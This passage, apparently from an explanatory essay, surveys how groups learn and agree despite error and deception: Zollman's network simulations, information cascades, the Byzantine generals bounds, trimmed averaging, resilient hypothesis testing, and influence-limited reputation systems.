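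In another version, half the doctors are permanently certain of one answer to the first problem and half of the other, so this belief could just as well be a political party or some other fixed identity. The doctors' opinions about the second problem still come to depend on which camp they are in, and chance determines which camp ends up with the true opinion.

A split can last only if some doctors are far enough apart to stop listening to each other altogether, which requires md to reach 1. The greatest possible distance is 1 with one problem, about 1.41 with two and 1.73 with three, so milder mistrust can divide doctors who compare themselves on more problems. Weatherall and O'Connor note that a different rule could have the opposite effect. If people based their trust on the problem they agreed on most, each additional problem would give them another chance to find common ground.

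Weatherall and O'Connor call their rule defensible for individuals but harmful to the community. However, the rule misjudges the evidence even in individual cases. All the doctors report their results accurately, and a doctor's beliefs don't affect how patients respond to a pill, so doctors should not discount each other's results, however much their beliefs differ. Discounting would make sense if people with false beliefs also tended to produce misleading data. The model therefore shows what happens when trust does not match trustworthiness, not that judging people by their beliefs is always a mistake. They themselves warn against blind trust in groups where some members try to spread false beliefs.

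The camps also depend on doctors who prefer A never trying B. These doctors trust their own results completely, so if they occasionally gave B to a few patients, they would eventually discover that B was better, without having to trust anyone else.

### When fewer links lead to better answers

The doctors' problem comes from economists, and Zollman had used it in 2007 to study who should see whose results. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. Only C and D think so, so only they test it. Both get a slightly discouraging result, which is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse as it is if the treatment is better. Their beliefs that the new treatment is better change as follows:

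| Researcher | Before the tests | If everyone sees both results | If C and D see only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone sees both results, all four beliefs drop below one half. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so no new evidence can change their minds. This happens with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, even though each researcher has reasoned correctly and counted every result once. If D had not known about C's result, D would have run another test and might have discovered the mistake.

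Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, with 10,000 runs for each. The groups used three networks: a cycle, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours; a wheel, which adds one researcher linked to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. Groups on the cycle found the better treatment most often, and those on the complete network least often. But among the groups that succeeded, those on the complete network were much faster.

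The same trade-off appeared when Zollman tried every possible network of up to six researchers. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one link would have cut the group in two. The five fastest had nearly every possible link. A network with few links confines an unlucky run of results to a few people, while others continue to test the new treatment. It also confines good news, which makes the group slow.

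This pattern, now known as the Zollman effect, needs rather special conditions. In Zollman's simulations the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with success rates for the new treatment between 50.1% and 70%, groups of 4 to 100 researchers, and batches of 1 to 6,000 trials per round. The cycle was noticeably more reliable than the complete network only when the group was small, the batches were small and the treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise the cycle just slowed researchers down.

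This is because protection against bad luck helps much only when bad luck is common. When the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials will make it look worse than the old one. At 51% the figure is about 25%, and at 60% such a batch almost never occurs. Large groups are also less vulnerable, because the members testing the new treatment are unlikely to all have bad luck at once.

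In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. That is probably too strong, because researchers often work on questions where the difference is small and data are scarce. In experiments that Zollman cites in the later survey, groups searching for the best solution to a difficult problem sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's work. Angere and Olsson (2016) review studies in social psychology and economics that found dense communication harmful in a wide range of cases. Grim, Singer and colleagues conclude in *Question Difficulty, Epistemic Success, and Convergence* that the effect of a network depends on the kind of question. A group has some reason to limit communication if it knows its question is hard, but it may not know this in advance.

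Mistrust is a poor substitute for having fewer links. In 2023, *Ignorance in Social Networks* reported simulations of a single bandit problem with m set to 1, so that agents discounted one another's evidence but could not split permanently. In groups of 16 on a complete network, with batches of 16 trials and a new treatment that worked 50.1% of the time, agents who fully trusted one another took 5,121 rounds on average to agree on the truth. Agents who gave less weight to evidence from those whose beliefs were further from their own took 14,649. These averages leave out groups that settled on the wrong answer. Discounting delayed agreement significantly at every setting tested, and stronger discounting delayed it more.

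Weatherall and O'Connor found that a little mistrust slightly increased the share of true beliefs in one version of their model, probably because slower learning prevented early mistakes. This benefit disappears once mistrust is strong enough to split the group permanently.

The arrangement of a network's links matters as well as their number. *Ignorance in Social Networks* also compared groups of 64 with about 3% of all possible links. Successful groups took about 69,000 rounds in a star, where everyone else is linked only to the person in the centre, and about 109,000 in a cycle. The star is faster because any result can reach everyone through the centre, but a mistaken person there would also have a great deal of influence.

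### What separates helpful from harmful communication

Four conditions account for most of the differences between these models:

| | More communication usually helps if | It can do harm if |
|---|---|---|
| What members pass on | They share observations and name the source | They share only conclusions or decisions |
| New evidence | It arrives whatever the group believes | It stops when the group gives up an option |
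| Quality of the evidence | Most results point the right way | Misleading results are common |
| Trust | It matches how accurate the source is | It depends on agreement |

No single condition is enough. Zollman's researchers shared their observations and trusted one another fully, but still went wrong because the evidence stopped.

*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) shows that letting one member see another's decision can make a later member less accurate. In its example, three people decide in turn between "yes" and "no", and each has a private clue that is right 90% of the time. The third person sees both earlier decisions. If the second person decides without seeing the first decision, each decision reveals a clue, and the third person is right 97.2% of the time. If the second person does see the first decision, and anyone whose evidence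 is evenly balanced says "no", the third person's accuracy drops to 93.6%. This is because the second person will always say "no" after a first "no", so the third person learns nothing from the second decision in that case. If people could see one another's clues instead of their decisions, the third person's accuracy would be the same whether or not the second person saw the first person's clue.

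Economists call a longer run of such uninformative decisions an information cascade. Everybody in it reasons correctly, and nobody counts the same evidence twice, but most of what the group knows never becomes public. In laboratory experiments that Zollman surveys, groups failed to use all their information, largely as the theory predicts. Some participants followed their own clue when, according to the theory, they should have followed the crowd, and this helped the people who decided after them.

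But more links can be best even if people see only each other's decisions. Noguchi and colleagues consider a case where a few clues are conclusive and the rest are weak. Someone who says "yes" after a long series of "no" must then have very strong evidence, and everyone who has watched the whole series can tell. If conclusive clues are rare and ordinary ones are fairly accurate, more people should decide independently before the others start watching. The best number of independent deciders falls as conclusive clues become more common.

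Sharing conclusions can also help when members have different kinds of evidence. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates 16 agents comparing two old theories of combustion. Under the phlogiston theory, a burning solid releases a substance and loses mass, while under the oxygen theory it gains mass. Both theories predict that gas is taken up. Eight agents observed only the gas and eight observed only the mass, which increased. When the agents exchanged only their estimates of what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

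The agents who measured the mass hardly changed their minds, since they already had the decisive evidence. Those who observed the gas could not have settled the question however much data they collected, so they had to rely on the others' conclusion. If the eight agents who measured the mass had shared a faulty balance, the same exchange would have spread their error to the whole group.

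## How many deceivers can a group tolerate and still agree?

Everyone in the last section's simulations was honest. Computer scientists have also studied the opposite extreme, in which some members may lie in any way they like, even telling different lies to different people. If every member can send messages to every other, the honest members can be certain of agreeing only if deceivers make up less than a third of the group. Even then, what they agree on may be false, depending on what evidence the honest members have.

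The problem came from engineering. A computer that has to be very reliable may contain several processors that do the same work and compare results. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, pointed out that a faulty processor might report different clock readings to two other processors, so that each calculates a different average. Tolerating one faulty processor takes four processors in total, although engineers had generally assumed that three were enough, according to a later note on the paper.

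### The Byzantine generals problem

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the problem as a story. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. The generals must all attack or all retreat, but some may be traitors. Computer scientists therefore call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different members.

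The core of the problem is how one general, the commander, can send an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution has to meet three demands:

- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Validity: if the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.
- Termination: every loyal lieutenant eventually decides.

If the generals can do this, each can take a turn as commander and send out their own opinion. All loyal generals then have the same list of opinions, so they will reach the same decision if they all apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

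Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says that the commander ordered a retreat. There are two possible explanations:

| | The commander told Lieutenant 1 | The commander told Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 reports | The traitor is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | attack | attack | "retreat" | Lieutenant 2 |
| Case 2 | attack | retreat | "retreat" | the commander |

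In case 1 the commander is loyal, so validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in case 2, so he must attack there too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 says. In case 2, then, Lieutenant 1 attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats, although both are loyal. Further messages do not help, because the traitor can keep telling the same story.

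Lieutenant 1 knows that one of the other two is a traitor but not which one. The program in Dragoni's police inquiry had a similar problem when two witnesses contradicted each other.

With four generals, two rounds of messages are enough. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants, and each lieutenant then tells the other two what order he received. Every lieutenant now has three versions of the order and obeys the majority, or retreats if there is no majority.

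Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. Lieutenants 1 and 2 both hear "attack" from the commander and from each other, so they attack whatever Lieutenant 3 tells them. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. All three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and they all attack. The traitor can choose which order the lieutenants follow, but they will all follow the same one.

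In general, a group of n members can tolerate up to F Byzantine members if and only if

n ≥ 3F + 1

To prove that a smaller group cannot succeed, Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to the case of three generals. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three could cope with one, because each of the three could play two of the six roles, and a single traitor would control only two roles. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so six cannot cope with two. The bound is the same if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

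Their procedure for larger groups repeats the relaying, so that members also report what others told them about a third member's message. Tolerating F traitors takes F + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. Sending one order takes 9 messages among four generals with up to one traitor, 156 among seven with up to two, and 3,609 among ten with up to three.

### What signatures change

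Traitors disrupt agreement mainly by misreporting what other generals said. They can't do this if every general signs their messages with a signature that nobody can forge and everybody can check.

Three generals can then cope with one traitor. The two lieutenants show each other their signed orders. If the commander sent "attack" to one and "retreat" to the other, both lieutenants see that the commander signed contradictory orders and must be the traitor, so both retreat by default. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, it cannot forge the commander's signature on an order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 follows the loyal commander's order to attack. With signatures, loyal lieutenants can agree on a commander's order no matter how many traitors there are.

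The signatures let the honest members identify a commander who sends two different orders. Without signatures, they may agree but never find out who the deceivers are, and Pease and colleagues note that their procedure need not reveal this. So a group can agree (Dragoni's first question) and still fail to detect its unreliable members (the third).

However, a signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true. Suppose half the members start with the opinion "attack" and the other half with "retreat", and everyone signs every message. Either half could be traitors who follow the procedure but lie about their opinion. If validity requires the honest members to adopt any opinion they all share, the right decision depends on which half is honest, and no message can reveal that. A group that wants to combine its members' opinions therefore needs an honest majority even with signatures.

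### Groups without a shared clock

The generals can tell when a message is missing, because they know the longest a messenger can take. Without such a limit, a member cannot tell whether a silent colleague has stopped for good or is only slow. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that, without this limit, no procedure that avoids random choices can guarantee a decision if even one member might stop. This holds even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives intact.

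The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. Each member starts with 0 or 1. If the starting values always determined the outcome, then changing them one member at a time from all 0s to all 1s would at some point switch the group's decision from 0 to 1. But the member whose value changed at that point might stop before sending anything. The others could not tell the two situations apart and would have to decide the same way in both. So for at least one set of starting values, the outcome must depend on the order in which messages arrive.

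Fischer and colleagues then show that while the outcome is open, the next waiting message can always be delivered, perhaps after some others, without settling the outcome. If this goes on forever, every message arrives but nobody ever decides. This can happen even if nobody stops, because the possibility that someone might stop prevents the others from waiting for everyone.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that such groups usually fail. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, showed that members who toss coins can reach agreement with probability 1. For six members, one of whom may be Byzantine, each round works as follows:

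1. Everyone sends their current value to everyone and waits for five messages, since the sixth may never come.
2. Anyone who finds the same value in at least four messages proposes that value to everyone. The others announce that they have no proposal. Everyone again waits for five messages.
3. Anyone who receives at least four proposals for a value decides on it for good. Anyone who receives two or three adopts it for the next round, and everybody else tosses a coin to choose their next value.

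Two honest members can never propose different values, because each would need four matching messages. Any two sets of four senders out of six share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest and sends the same value to everyone. If one honest member decides, at least three honest members have proposed that value. Every other honest member hears from at least two of them, adopts the value, and decides in the next round.

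If all five honest members toss coins, they get the same result one time in sixteen, so they will eventually agree by luck. In a large group this can take a very long time. Ben-Or proved that the expected number of rounds stays constant if the number of Byzantine members grows no faster than the square root of the group's size, but otherwise the expected number may grow exponentially. The method also requires more than five times as many members as Byzantine ones. *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987) reduced this to more than three times as many, the lowest ratio possible.

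Another way out is to assume something about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied groups in which there is a limit on delays but nobody knows what it is, or in which a known limit applies only from some unknown moment on. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions while messages are late, and they reach a decision once messages become punctual. The size that a group needs to tolerate F faulty members depends on the timing:

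| Limit on delays | Faulty members can only stop | Byzantine, with signatures | Byzantine, without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any size | Any size | n > 3F |
| Unknown, or not yet in force | n > 2F | n > 3F | n > 3F |
| None, and no random choices | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Signatures no longer lower the bound in the middle row. A member can wait for only n − F messages, since the other F may never come. The missing senders may be honest but slow, while F of the messages that did arrive may come from deceivers. That could leave only n − 2F messages from honest senders, which outnumber the deceivers' F messages only if n > 3F.

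### Agreeing on a number

Members who want to agree on a number, such as a temperature, can use a simpler method. Plain averaging has no defence against deceivers, because, as we saw earlier, one stubborn member can draw everyone else to any value it likes. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have therefore had members ignore the most extreme reports. In the version that LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analyse in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, each member does the following in every round:

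1. Collect the current values of all neighbours in the network.
2. Drop the F highest of the values above one's own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Do the same with the lowest values below one's own.
3. Average the remaining values with one's own.

Suppose A, B and C are honest and have the values 10, 12 and 17, while D is a deceiver. All four are neighbours and F is 1. To drive the others apart, D reports 0 to A and 100 to B and C:

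| Member | Own value | Values received | Values dropped | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12, 17, 0 | 17 and 0 | (10 + 12)/2 = 11 |
| B | 12 | 10, 17, 100 | 100 and 10 | (12 + 17)/2 = 14.5 |
| C | 17 | 10, 12, 100 | 100 and 10 | (17 + 12)/2 = 14.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest values has fallen from 7 to 3.5. If D repeats the same lies, the gap halves again in the next round. With plain averaging, A would have moved to 9.75 and the other two to 34.75.

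The honest members' values never leave the range in which they started. If a member keeps a deceiver's report that is higher than its own value, it must have dropped F other reports at least as high. At least one of the dropped reports came from an honest member, so the deceiver's report is no higher than an honest member's value. The same argument applies to low reports.

A moderate lie works better than an extreme one because other members are less likely to drop it. The honest members end up at about 10.8 if D always reports 10 to everyone, and at about 14.9 if D always reports 17. LeBlanc and colleagues note that in a simulated network of 14 members, a single deceiver could bring the others to any value within the range of their starting values by always reporting that value.

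### Which networks are good enough

Trimming also makes members ignore honest people. LeBlanc and colleagues give the example of two groups of four, in which each member is linked to the other three in their own group and to two in the other group. If one group starts with a, the other starts with b, and F is 2, every member drops both reports from the other group as extreme. Nobody changes their value, so the eight never agree, even though all of them are honest.

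The network therefore needs enough links between any two camps that might form. For any two separate groups of honest members, at least one group must contain someone who hears from at least F + 1 honest members outside it. If those reports all lie on the same side of this person's own value, the person drops at most F of them, so at least one remains and moves that value towards the outsiders'.

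In symbols, let N be the set of honest members and Vᵢ the set of honest members from whom member i receives reports. The condition is that for every two non-empty sets S₁, S₂ ⊂ N with no member in common,

|Vᵢ \ Sₖ| ≥ F + 1 for some k ∈ {1, 2} and some i ∈ Sₖ

where Vᵢ \ Sₖ contains the members of Vᵢ who are not in Sₖ. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network of honest members with this property (F + 1)-robust. (Robustness here concerns links, whereas earlier it meant coping with members who join or leave.) If the network is fixed and has at most F Byzantine members, trimming leads the honest members to agreement from every set of starting values if and only if this condition holds.

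When everyone hears everyone, the condition reduces to n > 3F, the same bound as for the generals. In sparser networks, the condition is hard to check because the number of pairs of sets grows exponentially with the number of members. A network of 14 members already has about 2.4 million pairs. Building a network that satisfies the condition is easier. LeBlanc and colleagues show that a group can start with a small network that satisfies it and link each new member to at least F + 1 existing members.

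Having fewer links protected the researchers in Zollman's simulations from one another's bad luck, but under this condition a group that trims reports needs many links to have any protection against deceivers. Removing links to slow the spread of honest mistakes may therefore leave members with too few to outvote the deceivers.

### Why agreement can be false

All these theorems define validity by what the honest members believed at the start, not by what is true. If all honest members start with the same false belief, validity requires them to keep it. The procedure must ignore a lone dissenter even when that member is right, because otherwise a single liar could overrule the group.

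Lamport and colleagues were aware of this limit. They wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not make the generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that a few traitors could change a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost equally divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This may be reasonable for a battle plan, but a question of fact has a right answer even when the group is closely divided.

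The first section's example has four honest members with 60% competence and one well-informed liar. The four can be certain of agreeing, because the group has more than three times as many members as liars, but the majority vote is right only 48% of the time. With five such honest members and two such liars, agreement is still certain, but the majority is right only 34% of the time.

For large groups with independent errors, we can compare the two limits directly. If honest members are right with probability p and a share q of the group always reports the wrong answer, average competence exceeds one half only if

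q < 1 − 1/(2p)

When p is 0.6, this gives the earlier limit of one deceiver in six. When p is 0.75, the limit is one third, the same as for agreement. So if honest members are right less than 75% of the time, a large group can be within the limit for agreement and still have too many deceivers to reach the right answer.

Another option is to count honest mistakes as faults, as Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) do for language models in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Every non-faulty member then starts with the right answer, so validity implies truth. But the bound now means that fewer than a third of the members can be mistaken or dishonest. A large group whose members are right 60% of the time would exceed that limit even without deceivers, although a majority vote would almost certainly give the right answer.

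Trimmed averaging has the same limit. If every honest thermometer reads three degrees too high, the group will agree on a temperature three degrees too high. LeBlanc and colleagues defend the method for sensors whose correct readings lie close together, so that any value in their range is a reasonable estimate. It is less suitable when one expert knows much more than the rest, because the other members will drop an accurate but unusual report just as they would a lie.

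Rewards can also help a group agree on the truth. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022), agents learn which neighbours to ignore. An agent gets a reward of +1 when it and all its neighbours hold the true value, and −1 otherwise. This training made groups with unreliable members agree on the true value more often, but the reward relies on a check from outside the group.

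### Learning the truth from evidence

In distributed hypothesis testing, honest members use their observations to identify the one true hypothesis on a fixed list. Each member makes a private observation in every round and knows how probable that observation would be under each hypothesis. One member's observations may not be enough to distinguish all the hypotheses, but for every pair of hypotheses, at least one member must be able to tell them apart.

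In *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019), each member keeps two sets of beliefs, one private and one shared. The member updates its private beliefs by Bayes' rule, using only its own observations. To form its shared beliefs, it takes the lowest probability for each hypothesis among its private belief, its previous shared belief and its neighbours' shared beliefs, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

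Suppose a machine has a fault in part A, B or C, and it is really in A. One member's observations can rule out B and another's can rule out C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first member's beliefs | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| The second member's beliefs | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Lowest of each | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Neither member alone could have identified A. Averaging their beliefs would have given A only 0.49. Over time, anyone who can tell that a hypothesis is false reduces their belief in it towards zero, and this low value spreads through the network. If everyone is honest and the network is well enough connected, every member learns the truth with probability 1. In the long run, they reject each false hypothesis at least as fast as the best-informed member could alone. The rule also avoids the double counting described in the last section, because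 hearing the same low value ten times does not lower the minimum.

This rule fails if there is even one deceiver, who can report a probability near zero for the true hypothesis and make everyone else reject it. Members can guard against this by dropping the F lowest reports on each hypothesis before they take the minimum. The lowest remaining report is then at least as high as some honest member's. But to reject a false hypothesis, the group now needs more than F honest members to report a low probability for it, because honest reports can be dropped too.

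Whatever rule a group uses, it needs extra witnesses. Suppose only two members can tell A from B, and one of them may be a deceiver. If one reports evidence for A and the other for B, the rest of the group cannot know whom to believe. In general, members who cannot distinguish two hypotheses themselves need at least 2F + 1 others who can, so that honest witnesses outnumber deceivers. This requirement is separate from the condition on group size, n > 3F. A group of a thousand with one deceiver easily meets that condition, but it can still go wrong if only two members have evidence on the question.

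Mitra and colleagues prove that a resilient version of their rule lets every honest member learn the truth despite Byzantine members, provided the members' evidence and the network meet certain conditions. A computer can check these conditions efficiently. When they hold, belief in false hypotheses falls exponentially fast.

Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, had proved a similar result with a different rule. Each honest member discards its neighbours' extreme beliefs, takes a geometric average of the rest, and combines that average with all its own observations so far. The deceivers in this model know the whole network, the rules and everyone's messages, and they can conspire.

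This rule works only if information can still spread after filtering. Su and Vaidya imagine removing all Byzantine members, then up to hF of the remaining incoming links to each honest member, where h is the number of hypotheses and F is the maximum number of Byzantine members. Whichever links they remove, there must be exactly one cluster whose members can all reach one another but hear from nobody outside. Those members must be able to work out the truth from their own observations, since they receive no other information. With ten hypotheses and one possible deceiver, the network must withstand the loss of up to ten incoming links per honest member. A second version of the rule compares the hypotheses two at a time, and its condition is much weaker and does not depend on h.

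These results come closest to answering Dragoni's questions, since the honest members quickly converge on the truth. But they assume that honest members keep receiving evidence they can interpret correctly, and the agents in Dragoni's 1996 experiment had no such evidence. An honest member with a badly calibrated instrument may become certain of a false hypothesis, so the group has to count that member among the F faulty ones.

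The members must also know F in advance, even though they do not know who the deceivers are or how many there actually are. Setting F too low may let a deceiver's reports survive the filtering, while setting it too high may discard evidence the members need. Because they keep no record of who has been right, a deceiver cannot gain influence by first earning their trust, but neither can an honest expert.

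## Can honest members stay accurate when liars can earn trust first?

Honest members can do almost as well as if they had known from the start who the liars were, but only if they eventually learn the true answers and new identities are scarce. The best-understood methods achieve this without deciding who is honest. One of them caps the harm each member can do at the amount of good that member has already done, plus a small allowance for newcomers.

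A group that wants to listen more to its best members has to keep track of who has been right, and a patient deceiver can build up a good record.

### How deceivers exploit track records

Suppose a group estimates each member's competence from past answers and weights votes by the logarithm of the odds, as described earlier. It adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each member's record so that short records don't look perfect. A deceiver who knows the answers gets the first 50 questions right, so the group estimates the deceiver's competence at 51/52, or 98%, and assigns a weight of 3.93. An honest member with a competence of 70% has a weight of 0.85. On question 51, the deceiver can lie and overrule four honest members who all agree, even though the four would win a simple majority vote.

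A deceiver can also join the group many times under different names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The false identities can vote together and praise one another, and the deceiver can abandon any that get caught. Some can build a good record without knowing anything. If 10,000 identities answer seven yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 78 will get all seven right, and the deceiver can keep using those.

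*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reviews what theorists have proved about such attacks. Under realistic assumptions, a group cannot prevent them without a central authority to vouch for identities. No reputation formula that treats all members symmetrically can withstand them, though some asymmetric formulas can. If a group distrusts every newcomer, members gain nothing by starting afresh under a new name, but the group also ignores honest newcomers.

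### A goal that assumes nothing about outsiders

In 2017 the researcher Jessica Taylor published an online essay on how people should form beliefs when deception is common. Taylor advised people to act on their own information and models of the world instead of deferring to a canonical perspective, meaning a single shared view such as a court's verdict. Taylor acknowledged that a shared view helps people coordinate and lets them penalise anyone who departs from it, but it absorbs private information slowly, and liars can distort it. If you see Bob steal your wallet, you have evidence that nobody else has, so you should guard your belongings around him even if you can't convince anyone else. Taylor also advised people to make what they know common knowledge where they can, so that others can build on it.

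Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, responded by proposing that the group look for a strategy whose followers do well whatever everyone else does. Ideally, their beliefs would be almost as accurate as if they had known one another's identities, pooled their information honestly and built a common account of the facts. The strategy must not assume that outsiders are kind, rational or few. Christiano thought this was probably possible even if 99% of people were adversaries, including some who would act in good faith until they could gain by stopping. Working out who is reasonable and then trusting them is hopeless in that setting, because the adversaries will look reasonable for as long as they need to.

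Meeting this goal takes more than ignoring the other members. In the earlier example of 101 voters, a member who does that can't be misled but is right only 60% of the time, while a majority vote of honest members is right 98% of the time. Members who follow Christiano's method should get close to 98% even if thousands of liars join the vote.

One reader of Taylor's essay objected that many people get by on received wisdom and that some would be worse off if they thought for themselves. Another answered that this is true only in stable societies with fairly benign sources of information. A more serious objection was that everyone takes countless facts for granted and nobody has time to examine them all. Christiano replied that people can hold a belief tentatively without constantly doubting it, by rechecking a few assumptions at random and looking again when someone points out that an important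 one may be wrong. Christiano was more sceptical than Taylor that real people could maintain a shared view at all.

Christiano's goal, as he stated it, assumes that the people who follow the strategy share information, so it isn't undermined by one reader's doubt that anybody would do so in such a hostile environment. The harder problem, as Christiano acknowledged, is information that others cannot verify, such as a report about Bob that may be true but that his enemies could also have made.

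### Limiting influence to what a member has earned

Christiano said the problem looked easy when a defection immediately leaves statistical evidence. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method for such a case. Their system uses other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like an item, such as a film. Once the user rates the item, the system can calculate how much each earlier rating raised or lowered its prediction error.

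The influence limiter gives every identity a small starting allowance of c/n, where n is the number of false identities the system should withstand and c is the total damage allowed from them. Before each new rating takes effect, the limiter reduces the rating's influence so that it can increase error by no more than the rater's allowance. The allowance later grows by the amount the rating reduced error, or shrinks by the amount it increased error.

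A simple version shows how this works. Let c be 1 and n be 100, so each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. The system predicts the probability that the user will like an item, and its error is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Without a given rater, the prediction for each item is 0.5, so the error is 0.25 either way. The rater always wants to move the prediction to 0.9. The first seven items really are good, and the rater lies about the eighth:

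| Rating | Allowance before | New prediction | Outcome | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.510 | liked | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.519 | liked | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.537 | liked | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.570 | liked | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.625 | liked | 0.249 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.706 | liked | 0.413 |
| 7 | 0.413 | 0.814 | liked | 0.628 |
| 8 | 0.628 | 0.900 | disliked | 0.068 |

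In the first round, the limiter lets the rater move the prediction by only 0.0099. If the user dislikes the item, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.26, which uses up the whole allowance. If the user likes it, the error falls to 0.24 and the allowance nearly doubles. By the eighth round, the rater has earned a large enough allowance to move the prediction all the way to 0.9.

The lie then raises the error by 0.56, from 0.25 to 0.81. But the seven honest ratings had already reduced the total error by 0.618, so the system is better off than if the deceiver had never joined. Further lies can add at most 0.068 to the error, which would bring the net damage to 0.01. A hundred such identities can do net damage of at most 1, however they time their lies.

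The limiter also gives raters no credit for copying an earlier rating that has already moved the prediction, because they earn credit only for changing the prediction in the right direction.

However, the total error in this guarantee doesn't reflect how important each question is. A deceiver could build up an allowance on trivial questions and use it on a vital one. The group could prevent this by counting errors on the vital question, say, 100 times as much as usual. The deceiver in the table, with an allowance of 0.628, could then move that prediction only from 0.5 to 0.506. But the group would have to know in advance which questions are vital.

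This protection reduces the influence of honest newcomers, because the system makes little use of their first few ratings. To withstand 10,000 false identities instead of 100, the system must cut the starting allowance from 0.01 to 0.0001, and an honest rater in the example then needs about seven more correct ratings to earn full influence. In general, the information that the limiter loses from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami proved that no other method with the same protection can do much better in the worst case, because false identities can rate by coin toss and a system needs a long record to distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser. The required record grows with the number of guessers, so a system that had to withstand an unlimited number of false identities would have to ignore every rater.

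The guarantee has another gap because the limiter measures only a rating's immediate effect. An attacker might enter a rating that does little harm itself but distorts how the system uses later ones. Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, allow for this. They compare their method with an ideal one that uses only the honest members' reports, which is close to Christiano's standard. In their model, attackers may report before, between or after the honest members, and may give good information for a while to build up influence. Their key step is to show that, under certain conditions, an attacker gets at least as much credit by reporting after an honest member as by reporting before, and the limits on influence already cover late reports.

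For this stronger guarantee, the group would have to learn the treatment's true recovery rate, not just that one patient recovered. The proof also requires that an honest member's gains don't vary too much relative to their average. Kutty and Sami believed this condition holds in general but did not prove it.

### Cooperation without knowing who is honest

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) had already achieved a version of the later goal for actions instead of beliefs. In its main example, members of a large community meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one member, Alice, can give up 1 unit of value to do the other, Bob, a favour worth 1 + ε on average. Each favour is worth either nothing or a larger amount, ρ. If Bob reports that he got nothing, the others can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice only pretended to help, or Bob is lying.

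Let a be the share of members who are honest, and suppose there have been k meetings per member. If the honest members had known one another and done favours only among themselves, each would have gained aεk on average. Under Christiano's protocol, each gains on average at least

aεk − Cρk^(2/3)/a

where C is a constant. This holds whatever the dishonest members do, and it doesn't depend on the size of the community. The potential gain grows in proportion to k, while the loss grows more slowly, so eight times as many meetings halve the share of the gain that the honest members may lose. Some loss is unavoidable. Christiano proved that honest members must collectively pay a cost that grows at least with the square root of k for each dishonest member, just to gather enough evidence to identify them.

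The protocol stores the probability that it will let each pair of members interact. Every probability starts at 1, so all members trust each other at first. After each interaction, a learning algorithm adjusts the probabilities based on the payoff. Because trust is set separately for each pair, groups with incompatible tastes can coexist in one system, and the guarantee holds for every group at once.

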